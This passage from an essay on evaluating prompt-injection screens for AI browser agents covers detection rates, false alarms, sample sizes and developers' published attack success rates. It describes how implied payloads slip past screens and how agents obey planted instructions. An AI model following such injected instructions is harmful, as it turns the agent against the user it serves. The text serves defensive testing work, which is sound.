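Implied payloads succeed four times as often as explicit ones without the screen and 72 times as often with it, because the screen blocks most explicit attacks but very few implied ones.

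Independence is a strong assumption. A forceful command might be both easier to detect and more likely to work, in which case the screen would tend to remove the most dangerous payloads and fewer attacks would succeed than the multiplication suggests. But a sentence that fits the page well might get past the screen for the same reason the agent accepts it as part of the task. The payloads that got through would then be more effective than average, and more attacks would succeed than the multiplication suggests.

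The last row of the table gives limits on undetected success that hold however detection and obedience are related. Undetected success can't be higher than either the miss rate or the rate at which the agent obeys. For implied payloads, it also can't be lower than 10%, because the agent obeys 20% of them and the screen blocks only 10%. Even if the agent would have obeyed every blocked payload, the other 10% would still succeed. The implied payloads are therefore more dangerous in this example whether or not detection and obedience are independent, but the 72-fold difference assumes that they are.

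Only running the whole system shows how the two are related in practice. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as an agent on 1,024 tasks, with and without their detector in front of it. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked, then continued the task. These are the results for the original injections and for clean pages, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

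| | No screen | With screen |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 41 (4.00%) | 14 (1.37%) |
| Clean tasks completed | 1,002 (97.85%) | 934 (91.21%) |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the attacked pages, so 56 got through. If detection and compliance were independent, about 4% of those 56 attacks, or roughly two, would have succeeded. The actual number of successes was 14. The injections the detector missed may have been unusually effective, or blocking a page may itself have achieved the attacker's goal. Elsewhere in the same experiment, 14 attacks succeeded although the detector had blocked the page, some of them because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. The researchers don't report how many of the successes in the table came from blocked pages, so either explanation could account for the gap.

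The effect on ordinary work is clearer. The detector flagged about 71 of the clean pages, and the agent completed 68 fewer tasks, so nearly every false alarm seems to have prevented a task from being completed. The stricter threshold would presumably have interrupted fewer tasks and let more injections through.

A detection rate can also overstate how much a screen helps, because the screen may be catching payloads that the agent would have ignored anyway. This may have happened with the browser extension Claude for Chrome. For the extension running Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published attack success rates of 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. Each figure comes from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could easily be chance. The older safeguards caught few of the attacks that worked on Opus, although they cut Claude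 Sonnet 4's rate from 13.8% to 10.7%, a drop unlikely to be chance.

For each run, the tester should record separately whether the attack succeeded, whether the agent completed the user's task, and whether its answer revealed the attack, because many successful attacks are covert. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the screen, 194 successful attacks changed something in the simulated application, and the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of them.

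### Most alerts may be false

The third invented example concerns a screen in daily use. One page in 10,000 carries an attack, and the screen has a detection rate of 98% and an FPR of 1.35%, about the same as Chen and colleagues' detector on HTML. Over a million pages, the screen would face:

- 100 attacked pages, of which it would flag 98
- 999,900 clean pages, of which it would flag about 13,500

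Only 98 of roughly 13,600 alerts would be real, or 0.7%. On the balanced test, nearly 99% of the same detector's alerts were real.

For half of the alerts to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alert per 10,000 clean pages. Attacks may also be rarer than in this example. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real. But attackers may target the pages or inboxes that agents read, so agents could encounter attacks at a higher rate than the web average.

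A screen can be useful even if most of its flags are false alarms. If a flag only triggers a slower and more accurate check, 13,500 false alarms in a million pages may be acceptable. If each flag stops the agent or asks the user to decide, users will probably learn to click through the warnings. Testers should therefore report what happens after a flag and how many false alarms to expect at a realistic rate of attack.

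### How many payloads does each group need?

Splitting a test into four kinds of payload makes each group smaller and each rate less certain. If a screen misses a share *m* of all payloads of some kind, the chance that it catches 50 in a row is (1 − *m*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is 5.8%. So a screen that misses none of 50 payloads may still have a miss rate of about 6%, at 95% confidence.

| Payloads tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible |
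|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

(For more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.)

A large benchmark can contain very few examples of some attack types. The test set of BrowseSafe++ has 9,175 attacked pages, but only two use encoded text and only ten have the injection at the end of a long document. A detector could catch every example of either type and still miss a quarter or more of such attacks in real use.

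The same arithmetic applies to agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but it is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and it can't be extended to scenarios unlike those tested.

Repeating one payload many times doesn't solve the problem, because repeated attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In February 2026, the news site VentureBeat described tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would almost certainly include at least one success. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the agent must have resisted some attacks much more reliably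 than others. Testing one payload 50 times is therefore much less informative than testing 50 different payloads once each. For the same reason, 50 light rewordings of one template shouldn't count as 50 payloads.

Comparing two groups takes more cases than showing that one of them does well. To distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 80% one by the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 200 payloads in each group. Testing both kinds on the same pages may reduce this number, because differences between pages would affect both groups equally. Making the seven copies described above for each of 200 scenarios would produce 800 attacked pages and 600 harmless ones, which a research team could manage.

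A test of that size can't measure very low rates. In the second invented example, only 0.25% of explicit attacks got past both the screen and the agent, so 200 runs would usually include no successes. Confirming an FPR below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean pages with no false alarms. For rates this low, a developer would do better to count false alarms in normal use than to build more test pages.

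### Fixed payloads go out of date

Chen and colleagues' tests with BrowseSafe++ show that a screen's score on fixed payloads does not predict how it performs against attackers who revise their payloads. A fixed set is still useful for comparing two screens or checking that an update hasn't made a screen worse.

A fixed test set also goes out of date even if no one targets the screen, because the payloads on the web change. BrowseSafe++ records when the browser agent first encountered each live injection. Attempts to change the agent's role made up 21.4% of the distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 and 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, the researchers also found 133 new combinations of attack type, placement and goal, on top of the 481 from 2025. Some of this shift may reflect changes in what the agent's own filter picked up, since most of the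 candidate pages came from that filter.

A pooled score can rise or fall when the mix of payloads changes, even if the screen performs the same on every kind. Because the injections are dated, a developer can run a stricter test by training a screen on injections up to a certain month and scoring it only on later ones. The researchers suggest this test, but their published results use test data from the same period as the training data.

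### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, so only the indirect results concern planted payloads. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The 96.23% figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

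The card also gives results on 1,810 attacks covering coding, computer use and other tools, selected from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated ASR was 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no matching result for Astra with the safeguards off, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the safeguards. The text of the prompt injection section also has no FPR or breakdown by whether the payloads were explicit or visible.

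Anthropic has published more about what its safeguards contribute. According to VentureBeat, the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the browser agent's ASR per attempt as 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The card also reports the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, a stricter measure. The February card for Opus 4.6 breaks down results by where the agent works, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

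These breakdowns can show that a browser agent is easier to redirect than a coding agent, but they don't separate results by payload type, so they can't show whether a screen catches only blunt commands. None of the Anthropic figures above is a false positive rate. Anthropic may report false alarms or finer categories elsewhere in its cards, since the Opus 4.6 card alone has 212 pages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. The summary also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Anthropic's practice may have changed again with its newest models, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

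Chen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the design described here than these developers' figures are, because they report attacks, false alarms and completed clean tasks for the same agent with and without a screen. However, they don't separate those results by the payloads' wording or visibility.

Government institutes could encourage a common format. A limited search found no guidance on testing input screens from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), though either may have published some.

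### The case for a single score

Developers have good reasons to publish a single detection rate pooled across all payloads. A buyer comparing ten screens can't easily weigh ten tables, and a developer with several rates may advertise only the best. The pooled rate is also more precise than separate rates because it uses every payload in the test. If the test had the same mix of payloads as real use, a buyer could use the pooled rate to estimate how many attacks the screen would catch.

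The mix of payloads in real use is unknown, however, and attackers can change it. An attacker who learns that a screen misses implied payloads can send only those. Screen A would detect 10% of that attacker's payloads, whatever its pooled score.

Pooled scores are also less comparable than they look. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results on Gray Swan's benchmark from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also within 15 attempts on attacks from Gray Swan. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings. A reader who compared OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra with Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 would be relying on two tests whose results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven points.

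For convenience, a developer can still publish a single score alongside the separate rates and the number of payloads behind each. Giving every kind of payload equal weight would stop the mix from affecting the score. If only the two wordings were counted, Screen A would then score 52.5% and Screen B 70%. A buyer who expects a different mix could apply their own weights to the separate rates.
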